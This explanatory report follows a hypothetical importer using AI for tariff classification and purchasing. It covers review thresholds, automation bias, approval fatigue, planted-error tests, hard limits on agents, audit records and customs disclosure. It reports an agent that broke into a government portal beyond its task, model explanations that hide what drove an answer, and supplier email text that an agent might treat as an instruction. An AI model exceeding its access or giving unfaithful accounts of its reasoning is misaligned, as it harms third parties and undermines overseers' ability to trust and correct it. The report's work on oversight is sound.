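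Results also vary a great deal with the goods. Marra de Artiñano, Riottini Depetris and Volpe Martincus (2026), in *Automatic Product Classification in International Trade*, found that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both older than GPT-5, assigned about 80% of six-digit codes correctly. *Benchmarking Harmonized Tariff Schedule Classification Models* (2024) compared commercial tools on US rulings, and the best one got 91 of 103 ten-digit codes right.

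The electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric reached 98% on its own products, as Kandappareddigari, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) describe in *Operationalization of Machine Learning with Serverless Architecture*. But its model chose among only about two dozen codes, and the company trained it on products whose codes its experts considered reliable, which probably removed many of the hard cases.

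*Evidence & Methodology*, from the vendor Harmonize.ai, claims 96.5% accuracy at ten digits on the ATLAS test products. Those products come from CBP rulings, and the company's system searches a database of 73,962 CBP rulings. The company does not say that it removed the test products' rulings from the database, so the system may have looked up some of the answers. Access to past rulings improved Lan and colleagues' best agent by only 0.3 percentage points on marketplace products.

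These tests cover models from 2026 and earlier, and newer models may do better. But the importer should not take p from any public test. If its system classified every line from scratch and got half of them wrong, every line's chance of error would be far above the threshold, and the company would again need ten specialists. A 1% error rate is plausible only because most lines are for repeat products whose codes a specialist has already approved.

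Software can catch some errors without a specialist. *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (2026) distinguishes outputs that are not six-digit codes from six-digit codes that do not exist in the tariff. Looking up each output in the current tariff catches both kinds and takes almost no computation.

### Estimating the risk of each line

To decide which lines to review, the importer needs an estimate of p for each line or group of lines. Many systems attach a confidence score to each code. A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 95 of every 100 codes with a score of 0.95 are correct.

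The confidence score that a language model states is often too high, according to research cited in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that training a model on people's ratings can increase this overconfidence. A score can also be calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the words or digits it produces, but these can be misleading too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that each kind of score helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the other. Recording both may therefore be worthwhile, although a score that predicts when a model will decline to answer may not predict when it will be wrong.

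The importer can calibrate scores against its own entries. Suppose specialists check 500 past lines with a score of 0.99 and find 20 errors. The real chance of error is 4%, so these lines need a review, even though the 1% chance implied by the score is below the threshold. The importer should repeat the check when its products, its suppliers' descriptions or the tariff change. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* warns that a calibration fitted on one set of questions is not guaranteed to hold for another.

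A cut-off chosen without such a check can waste a lot of work. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that inspects industrial surfaces for defects and sends every case with a confidence below 0.90 to a person. In a test of 270 cases, it sent 237 to people, and only two of those were errors. At $6 a review, each error found would cost $711, which might be reasonable for a dangerous defect but not for a $400 customs error. Both errors appear to have been among the 14 cases that scored below 0.60, but two errors are far too few to justify moving the cut-off there.

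Sometimes a case needs more information before anyone can review it. *When to Trust the Map* (2026), which matches software vulnerabilities in cars to known attack methods, uses a calibrated probability to sort proposed matches into three groups. The system confirms the most certain ones, an analyst reviews the next group, and the rest are held until there is more evidence. If an invoice lists only "steel part", the importer should likewise ask the supplier what the part is before a specialist spends ten minutes guessing.

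A confidence score also doesn't measure whether a specialist would do better. Suppose a line has a 20% chance of error, but it depends on a fine point that specialists get right only 5% of the time when the system is wrong. Reviewing it prevents $4 of losses on average, which is less than the review costs. Reviewing a line with a 4% chance of error prevents $14.40 on average if specialists catch 90% of the system's errors.

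Methods for *learning to defer* try to take this into account by training on experts' decisions as well as the model's. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with first framing the problem this way. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) generalizes the importer's rule: consulting an expert is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than the expert's fee. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), a system learns who is good at which cases while keeping each person's workload within a long-run limit.

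The main difficulty is that the system normally gets an expert's decision only on the cases it sends to one. If it wrongly treats valves as safe, no specialist looks at valves and nothing corrects the mistake. The importer's random sample helps here too, because it includes lines the system would not have sent. With only one and a half specialists, the importer probably has too little data to train a deferral model well, but it can start with an error rate for each product family and a calibrated cut-off.

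### Where expected loss is a poor guide

Errors on a few lines could cost far more than the average loss of $400. Suppose that for ten of the 9,000 low-risk lines, a wrong code could cost $200,000. Even if the chance of error is only one in 1,000, reviewing such a line prevents $140 of losses on average. The importer should therefore estimate L separately for each group of goods.

The importer may not be able to estimate p for such goods. It would have to check about 30,000 lines to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error of a kind that affects one line in 10,000. At 440 lines a month, this would take almost six years. The formula also treats a one in 1,000 chance of losing $400,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $400, but a company with $300,000 in the bank would survive only the smaller loss. The directors should set a limit on the possible loss per line and have a specialist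 review every line above it, however unlikely an error seems.

Repeated errors have the opposite effect, making some reviews of low-risk lines worthwhile. Suppose each error among the 9,000 lines affects a family of 100 lines. Checking one line properly then shows whether the other 99 are right. At half an hour for each of the 90 families, the checks cost $1,620 and prevent $25,200 of losses. Preventing the same losses line by line would have cost $54,000.

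A second AI model used as a cheap reviewer may miss the first model's errors, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among more accurate models, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

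Two AI models can agree on a tariff code and both be wrong. Zhang and colleagues ran their workflow with two related models, which agreed on 489 of the 632 six-digit codes. The larger model matched the published code for 406 products, so the two must have agreed on at least 83 codes that differed from the published ones. Some of those published codes may have been wrong. Still, an importer can send a product to a specialist when the models disagree, but should not treat their agreement as a substitute for review.

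Some legal duties apply whether or not a review is worth its cost. If the law requires a person to decide on a driver's dismissal, the employer can't leave the decision to an AI, even if the AI rarely makes mistakes. A company also isn't entitled to sell to a sanctioned buyer just because it is willing to pay the penalty.

*Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the US think tank IAPS, sets the acceptable number of errors in classifying goods for export control at zero. It then asks that a model be at least as reliable as a human licensing officer, which is a lower standard because officers make mistakes too. IAPS also argues that checking a classification takes as much effort as making one. If that were true of tariff codes, a review would take the importer's specialists half an hour and cost $18, and the threshold would rise to 6.4%. The high-risk lines would still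 be worth reviewing, but reviewing them would take 500 hours a month, more than twice the hours the importer has.

The importer can use the threshold to decide where to look for errors, but not whether to correct the ones it finds. If it finds a wrong code on the pump parts in the random sample, it has to correct the code, even if that costs more than the expected penalty.

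## Keeping reviewers able to catch errors

When the importer calculated which lines to review, it assumed that its specialists catch 70% of the wrong codes they see, but nobody had measured this rate. The rate can also fall without anyone noticing, because a specialist who misses an error leaves the same record as one who correctly approves a line.

### How a review becomes a formality

Suppose a new specialist starts reviewing high-risk lines in January. She opens every product drawing and reads the tariff notes. Nine out of ten codes are correct, so most of this work changes nothing. By March, she opens the drawing only when a code looks odd.

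People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. As the classification system improves and its errors become rarer, the importer's specialists may therefore miss a larger share of them.

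The system's answer also influences what looks odd to the reviewer. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. If the screen shows "pump part" before she opens the drawing, she looks for the features of a pump part and usually finds some.

Approving a product code the AI suggests takes one click, while changing it means finding the right code, writing a reason and perhaps calling the supplier. If managers count lines reviewed per hour, careful specialists look less productive than their colleagues. After a year or two, specialists are also out of practice at classifying products themselves and may not recognise a wrong code even when they look closely.

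In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this kind of problem an *irony of automation*. Her argument, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), is that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails.

### What people do when the AI is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. A specialist makes an error of commission when she approves a wrong code, and an error of omission when she overlooks a missing export licence because the system raised no alert. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributes automation bias to the way people divide limited attention.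 If so, telling reviewers to be careful will do little to prevent these errors.

Many of the best recent experiments come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included critically evaluating AI output. Each diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

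The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another study, of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy below what they achieved with no advice.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

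Other studies have found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so wrong advice misled the pathologists more than 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make these changes more frequent, but when they happened under time pressure, the pathologists' estimates were further off.

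*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks from their own jobs, and similar studies that did find bias had only weak evidence of it. A trial in ordinary medical practice, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, also found no sign that physicians were copying the AI's text into their notes, but it did not test how they responded to wrong advice.

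The importer's specialists are experts doing their own job, which is reassuring. But they review hundreds of similar lines a month, while each physician in the Pakistani trial saw only six cases, so the importer cannot estimate its catch rate from a medical study.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to customs work, in which 2,784 people checked suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. The researchers told participants that the figures came from an AI, but had chosen the errors themselves. Participants corrected 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply a definition. A tariff specialist should know the rules better than these participants did, but the result suggests that she will catch a mistyped digit more easily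 than a misread tariff note. A language model is more likely to misread the note than to mistype a digit.

People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect. It may have been too small, or people may already have been trying their best.

### Approval fatigue

An AI agent may ask for approval dozens of times in one task. *Approval fatigue* sets in when people have answered so many of these requests that they stop reading them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both consider this fatigue a core weakness of approving each action separately. Google DeepMind researchers also expect attackers to induce it.

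*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that handle users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. The reports provide little evidence of how often approvals prevent damage, because people rarely report damage that was prevented.

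Fatigue does not explain all careless approvals. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action allowed 96 of 238 unrequested actions (40%), though 18 requests are unlikely to have exhausted anyone. Some participants may have found the extra actions useful.

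Another group could set rules in advance, such as "never spend money" or "ask before deleting". They received about 11 approval requests on average instead of 18, but let through about 60% of the unrequested actions, mostly by approving them when asked. Yan's result shows that reducing the number of requests may not be enough to make people read them. It does not prove that fewer requests make people careless, because the two arrangements differed in several ways.

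*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who pays less attention with each case, and finds that sending this reviewer more cases can make the whole arrangement less safe. The result comes from a calculation, not an experiment with people, so the importer cannot use it to work out how many lines are too many to send for review.

### Rules that require a human reviewer

Many laws and policies treat a human reviewer as a safeguard against a faulty system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 of them and argues that they can do harm. He cites evidence that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Training people and telling them to verify the output do not reliably remove automation bias, and people who override an algorithm often make the result worse. Requiring human review therefore makes a flawed system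 seem safe enough to use. It also shifts blame for the system's errors from the managers who chose it to the employees who operate it, similar to the unfair blame Elish describes.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The court required written warnings about the program's weaknesses and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green replies that a score with no effect on sentences is pointless. If it does affect them, judges need to be able to correct its errors, and the evidence suggests that they often override such scores in harmful ways.

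Green would keep human review, but he proposes that a government agency should have to justify in writing why it wants to use an algorithm, including evidence that the planned oversight works, and get approval after public review. If an algorithm is so unreliable that people must override it often, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Green's argument is strongest for predictions about people, where nobody can look up the right answer. A tariff specialist can consult the legal text and past rulings, and the inventory experiments showed that people can improve on a system when they have information it lacks. Green also mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But his demand for evidence applies to the importer too. Telling CBP that a specialist reviews every high-risk line is weak proof of reasonable care unless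 the importer can also say how many errors she catches.

### Whether supervising AI makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI company Hugging Face, go further than Green. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise AI agents gradually lose the attention and skill that supervision requires. Theirs is a position paper that draws on very different kinds of evidence.

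| Claim | Evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Experts lose skill when they work with AI | Endoscopists' performance after AI arrived in their clinics | Measured, but not in a randomised trial |
| People engage less when AI helps them | Brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity | Measured, but says nothing direct about catching errors |
| Reviewing an agent's work is dull, and attention slips | Blog posts by a developer and a doctor, and an anonymous Reddit post | Self-report |
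| Tired approvals train systems to produce output that tired people approve | An argument about how companies train models on users' feedback | Not measured |

The endoscopy study is the most relevant to the importer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. A change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The doctors were also using AI as an aid rather than supervising an agent.

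None of the evidence in the table shows how many errors people catch after months of supervising AI agents. The claim that supervision makes people worse at catching errors is therefore plausible but unproven. An importer can test this among its own specialists by measuring the share of errors they catch twice a year.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its supervisor has to follow a plan of many steps while it runs. They partly accept that better tools could make review effective again, but point out that explanations depend on the same attention and skill that people are losing. They also argue that a better interface alone cannot fully prevent approval fatigue in long sessions, or make up for a mismatch between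 what a reviewer can do and how the system works.

### Redesigning the review

The best evidence that design can help comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial fairly close to current practice as of 2026. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without this information (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

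The importer should expect its own traffic light to work less well, because the researchers inserted the errors on purpose, and other models can probably recognise such errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. Different models often make the same mistake with tariff codes, and the light would then be green despite the error.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. It does not eliminate over-reliance, since the pathologists who dropped 38 correct answers had already made their own estimates. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may like such systems less. Deciding first also takes time, and the importer has less than half the hours needed to classify every high-risk line from scratch. A specialist could instead write down the product's material and function before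 seeing the code, which would add about 33 hours at two minutes a line.

Showing reviewers the system's reasons sometimes makes them over-rely on it, but *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A fluent paragraph on why a product is a pump part is about as hard to check as the tariff code itself. A drawing with the words "plastic housing" highlighted, shown next to the tariff note on plastics, is much easier to check. The screen should also show what an approval will do, for example that the code will apply to 100 lines worth $5 million.

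There is less direct evidence for a *limit on caseload*, but the arithmetic supports one. The importer's 240 hours allow 1,440 ten-minute reviews a month only if reviewers take no breaks and do nothing else. A limit of 40 reviews a day would leave a full-time specialist 80 minutes for everything else. The team, equal to one and a half full-time specialists, could then review 1,200 lines in a month of 20 working days. After the 1,000 high-risk lines, it could review a random sample of 200 lines instead of 440. The importer would learn more slowly whether its low-risk lines are really low-risk, but it could trust each review more.

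Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI, but they give no figures for how much these help. In one study they cite, a 1996 flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people monitored an automated engine display. Some of them did the task by hand for ten minutes and afterwards detected significantly more failures than those who had only monitored. Ten minutes in a simulator is very different from a year of customs work, but the result suggests that doing the task can help people supervise it.

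The importer can combine rotation with practice. Of the roughly 60 new products that arrive each month, the specialists could classify six without seeing the system's draft codes. At half an hour each, this would take three hours a month. These products have to be classified anyway, and comparing the specialists' codes with the system's drafts gives the company an independent check on both.

Reviewers also need protection when they refuse to approve something. Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the correct one. Overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. But a missed error can cost the importer more than a second look at a correct code, so the importer should let a specialist reject a code without finding the right one. She could send the line to a colleague, and the delay should not count against her.

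Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny and keeping review independent of anyone who benefits from an approval. Nobody has shown how much either measure raises the share of errors that reviewers catch. The importer should also count how often the specialists reject correct codes, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting every code, which would make the review useless.

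### Why a low override rate proves nothing

The override rate, which managers often look at first, is the share of the system's outputs that reviewers change. It doesn't show how many errors they miss. Suppose specialists correct 20 wrong codes out of 1,000, an override rate of 2%. If the system made only those 20 errors, they caught them all, but if it made 100, they missed 80.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. A company that gives its system more authority because nobody objects to its output may be doing so only because its reviewers are too tired to object.

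A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are catching errors either. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often, which gives organisations a reason to encourage overrides. But judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and more people stayed in jail as a result. If the importer told its specialists to change at least 5% of codes, they would no doubt do so even if fewer codes were wrong.

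Review times have a similar weakness. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones. A specialist who takes ten minutes to approve a suggestion may still not have read the drawing, although an approval after ten seconds shows that she did not.

### Planting 50 known errors

A company can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding known errors to their queue. Airports test security screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

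At the importer, the auditor should run the test, since she does not review codes herself. She copies 50 old lines whose correct codes are certain and gives each copy a wrong code of a kind the system has produced before. She then mixes two or three copies a day into the high-risk queue over a month. The specialists know a test is under way but not which lines are part of it. The software must keep the copies out of the broker's feed, because filing one would mean knowingly giving CBP a false code.

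Suppose the specialists catch 35 of the 50 errors. Their measured catch rate is 70%, but it depends partly on luck, such as which errors they saw on a good day, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%. Individual results are even less certain. If one specialist sees 25 of the errors and catches 17, the interval for her catch rate runs from 48% to 83%, which is far too wide to compare her fairly with a colleague.

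The total can also hide a serious weakness. Of 50 planted errors, the specialists might catch 24 of the 25 mistyped digits but only 11 of the 25 misread materials. The auditor should therefore record the result for each kind of error.

Planting errors raises the error rate that reviewers see. The 1,000 high-risk lines already contain about 100 wrong codes, so adding 50 raises the rate only from 10% to 14%. But the random sample of 440 low-risk lines contains about four. Adding 50 there would raise the rate from 1% to 11%, and the specialists would probably catch a larger share of errors than usual because errors had become common. In that sample, the auditor should plant about five a month and pool the results over time.

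Mitchell and colleagues warn that tests like this are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the results to judge employees. If pay depended on the score, specialists would have a reason to look for test lines and alert each other to them. The importer should use the results to judge the arrangement. When results are poor, it should offer specialists a break, a smaller caseload or retraining.

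The importer should decide before the test which result would be too low. Suppose the chief operating officer will accept at most 140 wrong lines a month. About 90 come from low-risk lines, so the specialists may miss no more than 50 of the 100 errors on high-risk lines, which means a catch rate of at least 50%. To be reasonably sure of this, the importer should require the whole confidence interval to lie above 50%. Catching 35 of the 50 errors in the test would be enough, but catching 31 (62%) would not, because the interval would start at 48%.

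If the specialists catch 31 or fewer of the test errors, the importer should stop relying on their review to keep errors within the limit and add another safeguard until it has fixed the problem. It should keep reviewing, because by the threshold formula, checking a high-risk line pays for itself even at a catch rate of 15%. For the kinds of product where specialists missed the most errors, it can hide the system's codes and have people classify from scratch, with help from an outside broker if necessary. Before it returns to the old arrangement, the specialists should pass a new test with 50 different errors.

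Possible sanctions matches need a stricter rule, because a single miss can send goods to a sanctioned buyer. Even if the analyst caught all 50 planted matches, her true catch rate could be as low as 93%, so a test of this size can't show that she misses almost nothing. If she misses even one, the importer should have a second analyst check every release until it knows why she missed it.

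## Limits, records and what to do after an error

Specialists who catch 70% of the errors in the decisions they review still miss 30%. The importer therefore needs limits that apply even without a reviewer, and records that let it find and correct the errors that get through.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

A written instruction from the importer never to place an order above $10,000 would probably not have stopped its purchasing agent from ordering 60 pallets of pump seals. The agent had mistaken cartons for pallets, so it would have calculated a total of 60 × $50 = $3,000, which is well within the limit, but the order committed the company to $120,000.

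A language model receives instructions as text, in the same input as stock figures and supplier emails. An instruction makes some actions less likely but does not rule them out. The model may also treat text in a supplier's email as a newer instruction.

Leaving an action out of the instructions doesn't prevent it either. In June 2026 an agent that OpenAI had told to research medical spending broke into an Australian government statistics portal. "It wasn't asked to," said the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, according to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

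A limit is a check in separate software that the agent can't change or skip. The importer's ordering system can read the total on the supplier's order page and refuse to send any order above $10,000, whatever total the agent calculated. These checks can have flaws too. The Australian portal was supposed to keep outsiders out of its internal files, but the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. So the importer should try to get around its own limits before relying on them, for instance by having a copy of the agent try to place a $10,001 order in a test environment.

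### Building the limits

An agent needs its own login, as the classification system does, so that its permissions can be narrower than any employee's. In TechFinitive's *AI agents can make changes. They cannot own the consequences*, the software entrepreneur Petr Svoboda proposes that an agent may take an action only if a person has delegated it, that person may currently take it, and company policy permits it at the time. Suppose the importer's planner may approve orders up to $50,000 and delegates approval of orders up to $10,000 to an agent. If the company later cuts her limit to $5,000, the agent's limit also falls to $5,000.

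| Limit | Rule for the purchasing agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | $10,000 an order without approval, and $25,000 a day in total | Small orders that nobody needs |
| Quantity cap | 120 cartons of pump seals a month, counted in single cartons | The wrong seals in the right quantity |
| Permitted counterparties | Approved suppliers only, paid through bank accounts already on file | A bad order to a good supplier |
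| Expiry date | Permission ends on 30 June | Any error before then |
| Delayed execution | Orders above $2,000 wait until ten the next working morning | Errors that nobody looks for while the order waits |
| Separate approval | A planner releases any order above $10,000 | Orders she approves without reading |

The limits work better together. With only a cap on each order, the agent could buy all 2,400 cartons in twelve orders of $10,000. The daily cap would spread these orders over six days, and the quantity cap would stop them on the first day. A delay is suitable for pump seals the company needs in three weeks, but with a delay the company would lose the last space on a ship to Vancouver.

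*Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes one security threat that includes overspending, using a permission nobody granted and acting after a permission has lapsed. Its remedy relies on cryptographic proofs, but a single company can enforce budgets and expiry dates with ordinary access controls.

The approval step needs the most care, because an agent that can approve its own orders has no limit. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes moving approval from each agent's workflow to a separate component that serves all of a company's agents. An agent sends this component a request with the proposed action, its context and a confidence level. The component selects who should answer and whether to contact them by email or a faster channel, then returns their answer to the agent. The company can then change an approval threshold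 for all its agents at once.

But this design relies on the agent to request approval, and an agent that miscalculates the total of a $120,000 order as $3,000 would not request it. The importer's ordering system should therefore require approval itself and reject any large order without it. The agent should also have no access to the planner's password or her mailbox, where it could click the approval link.

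Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, a company may be able to automate them safely. But tired reviewers also approve repeatedly, so the importer should first plant some errors and see whether the planner catches them.

None of these limits can detect a wrong decision. A wrong tariff code is as short as a correct one and goes to an approved broker, so the importer can often find the error only by checking its records.

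### What a record must hold

Suppose CBP asks in 2029 why an entry from March 2027 carried a particular code. By then the specialist may have left and the vendor may have retired the model. To reconstruct the decision, the importer needs the following for each line.

| Item | What the importer stores |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The exact text and images that the model received, and the supplier's original documents |
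| Versions | The model, the software around it, its instructions and the edition of the tariff |
| Rule in force | The delegation record and the list of approved codes on that day |
| Output | The code, any confidence score, and what the software sent to the broker |
| Reviewer | Who reviewed the line, what her screen showed and which documents she opened |
| Time spent | When she opened the line and when she decided |
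| Override | The old code, the new one, and her reason for the change |

Svoboda would also record how to reverse each action. He wants software to create the record as part of the action, because piecing it together later from separate logs takes too long in an emergency. The software that sends codes to the broker should write the record, and neither the model nor its maintainers should be able to edit it.

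US importers generally have to keep entry records for five years, so they need to keep the evidence behind an approved code for five years after the last entry that uses it. If a specialist approved a code in January 2025 and the system still uses it for an entry in December 2027, the company needs her notes until December 2032.

A language model can also write a paragraph explaining why it chose a code. If a company stores this explanation as its record, the record may not show what produced the code, because the explanation is just another output. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave language models questions after a set of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A), and their explanations supported that choice without mentioning the pattern.

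If the importer has the inputs and model version on file, it can test the model's explanation for a decision. Suppose the output gives a product's shape as the reason for choosing the code for pump parts. A specialist reruns the case ten times, changing only the supplier's name, and gets a different code in nine runs. The name evidently affected the choice, despite the stated reason. The explanation can still help a reviewer find a tariff note, as long as she reads the note.

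### A credential that names the company behind an agent

The importer's records are of little use to a supplier or customs officer who receives a message from an unknown agent and can't easily check which company authorised the agent, or what it is authorised to do. US-PECC describes a proposal to solve this by extending a system run by the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which already covers almost three million organisations. Each has a 20-character identifier linked to verified company data, which typically costs less than $100 a year.

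Under the proposal, the importer would use GLEIF's existing digital credentials to issue its purchasing agent a credential stating what the agent may do. The agent would sign every transaction with it, and the supplier's software could trace the signature back to the importer. In the pump seals case, the supplier did not know that the agent had a $10,000 limit. If the credential had stated the limit, the supplier's software could have rejected the $120,000 order, and a supplier that accepted it anyway would have had a weaker claim.

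The identifiers and company credentials exist, but using them for AI agents is only a proposal. The projected benefits include faster verification, less fraud and easier use across borders, but there are no figures for them. These benefits depend on companies issuing the credentials and on customs computer systems being able to check them. Countries with their own digital identity schemes may also see no need for another one.

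A valid credential would not show that the agent had made a good decision. For example, a document with the wrong tariff code could still have a valid signature. The case study, which PECC's committee for the French Pacific territories submitted, acknowledges this limit and suggests separate technology to verify agents' behaviour.

### Six weeks of wrong codes

On Monday 1 March 2027, the importer's trade systems manager installs an update to the classification system. The model is the same, but the new software passes it only the first 40 characters of each product description. One product's full description is "Replacement part for centrifugal pumps: electronic controller". The model no longer receives the last two words, so it matches the controllers to the family of pump parts, which carry 6% duty. Controllers carry 9%.

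On 12 April a specialist checking the random sample opens a controller's drawing and sees the mistake. By then the broker has filed 60 lines of controllers, each line worth $20,000. The importer has underpaid 3% of $1.2 million, or $36,000.

*Stopping the system.* The delegation record lets any specialist suspend the system for one product family, so she immediately suspends it for pump parts. She doesn't yet know the cause, and other products may be affected, so Helen Marsh, the head of customs, withdraws the system's authority for all products. Staff go back to the list of approved codes, and the broker holds every line it has not yet filed. The purchasing agent has its own login and keeps working. Nobody deletes or reinstalls anything until the trade systems manager has copied the records and the faulty version.

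*Finding the entries.* The system has handled about 13,800 lines since the update. Each record includes the software version and the part number, so the manager can list these lines and compare each code with the one the same part had before 1 March. Only the controllers' codes have changed. He also compares the stored inputs with the suppliers' documents and finds the missing words. Parts first imported after 1 March have no earlier code, so a specialist checks those by hand.

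Customs has not yet settled the duty on any of the 60 lines, so the broker can still correct the entry summaries. The importer pays the $36,000. Marsh also has to check whether the correct code brings other requirements, such as an additional duty or a permit.

### Disclosing the error to customs

If CBP found the error first and treated it as negligence, the penalty could reach twice the lost duty, or $72,000. Under 19 USC 1592(c)(4), in GovInfo's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, an importer can avoid most of that penalty by disclosing the violation before CBP begins a formal investigation, or without knowing that one has begun. The penalty for negligence or gross negligence then cannot exceed interest on the unpaid duty, counted from the day customs settled the entry. The importer must still pay the duty.

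Customs has not settled these entries, so no such interest has built up. Under CBP's guidelines, in the eCFR's *Fines, Penalties, and Forfeitures*, the importer therefore owes no monetary penalty, although it may owe ordinary interest for paying duty late. If it had discovered the error a year after customs settled the entries, the maximum penalty would have been about $2,520, assuming 7% interest.

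According to the eCFR's *Prior disclosure*, a valid disclosure must identify the kind of goods and the entries concerned, explain how and when the false statements came about, and give the correct information. The importer can disclose by telephone and confirm in writing within ten days. It has 30 days from the first disclosure to supply anything it did not know at the start, and CBP can extend this deadline. It can pay the duty later, within 30 days of CBP's calculation.

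These deadlines let the importer report early, which matters because it can't see when an investigation begins. For CBP, an investigation begins on the date it records in writing that it suspects a violation. If CBP had done so on 9 April, the importer would have to prove that it didn't know about the investigation. CBP would normally presume that the importer knew if a customs agent had asked it about the controllers.

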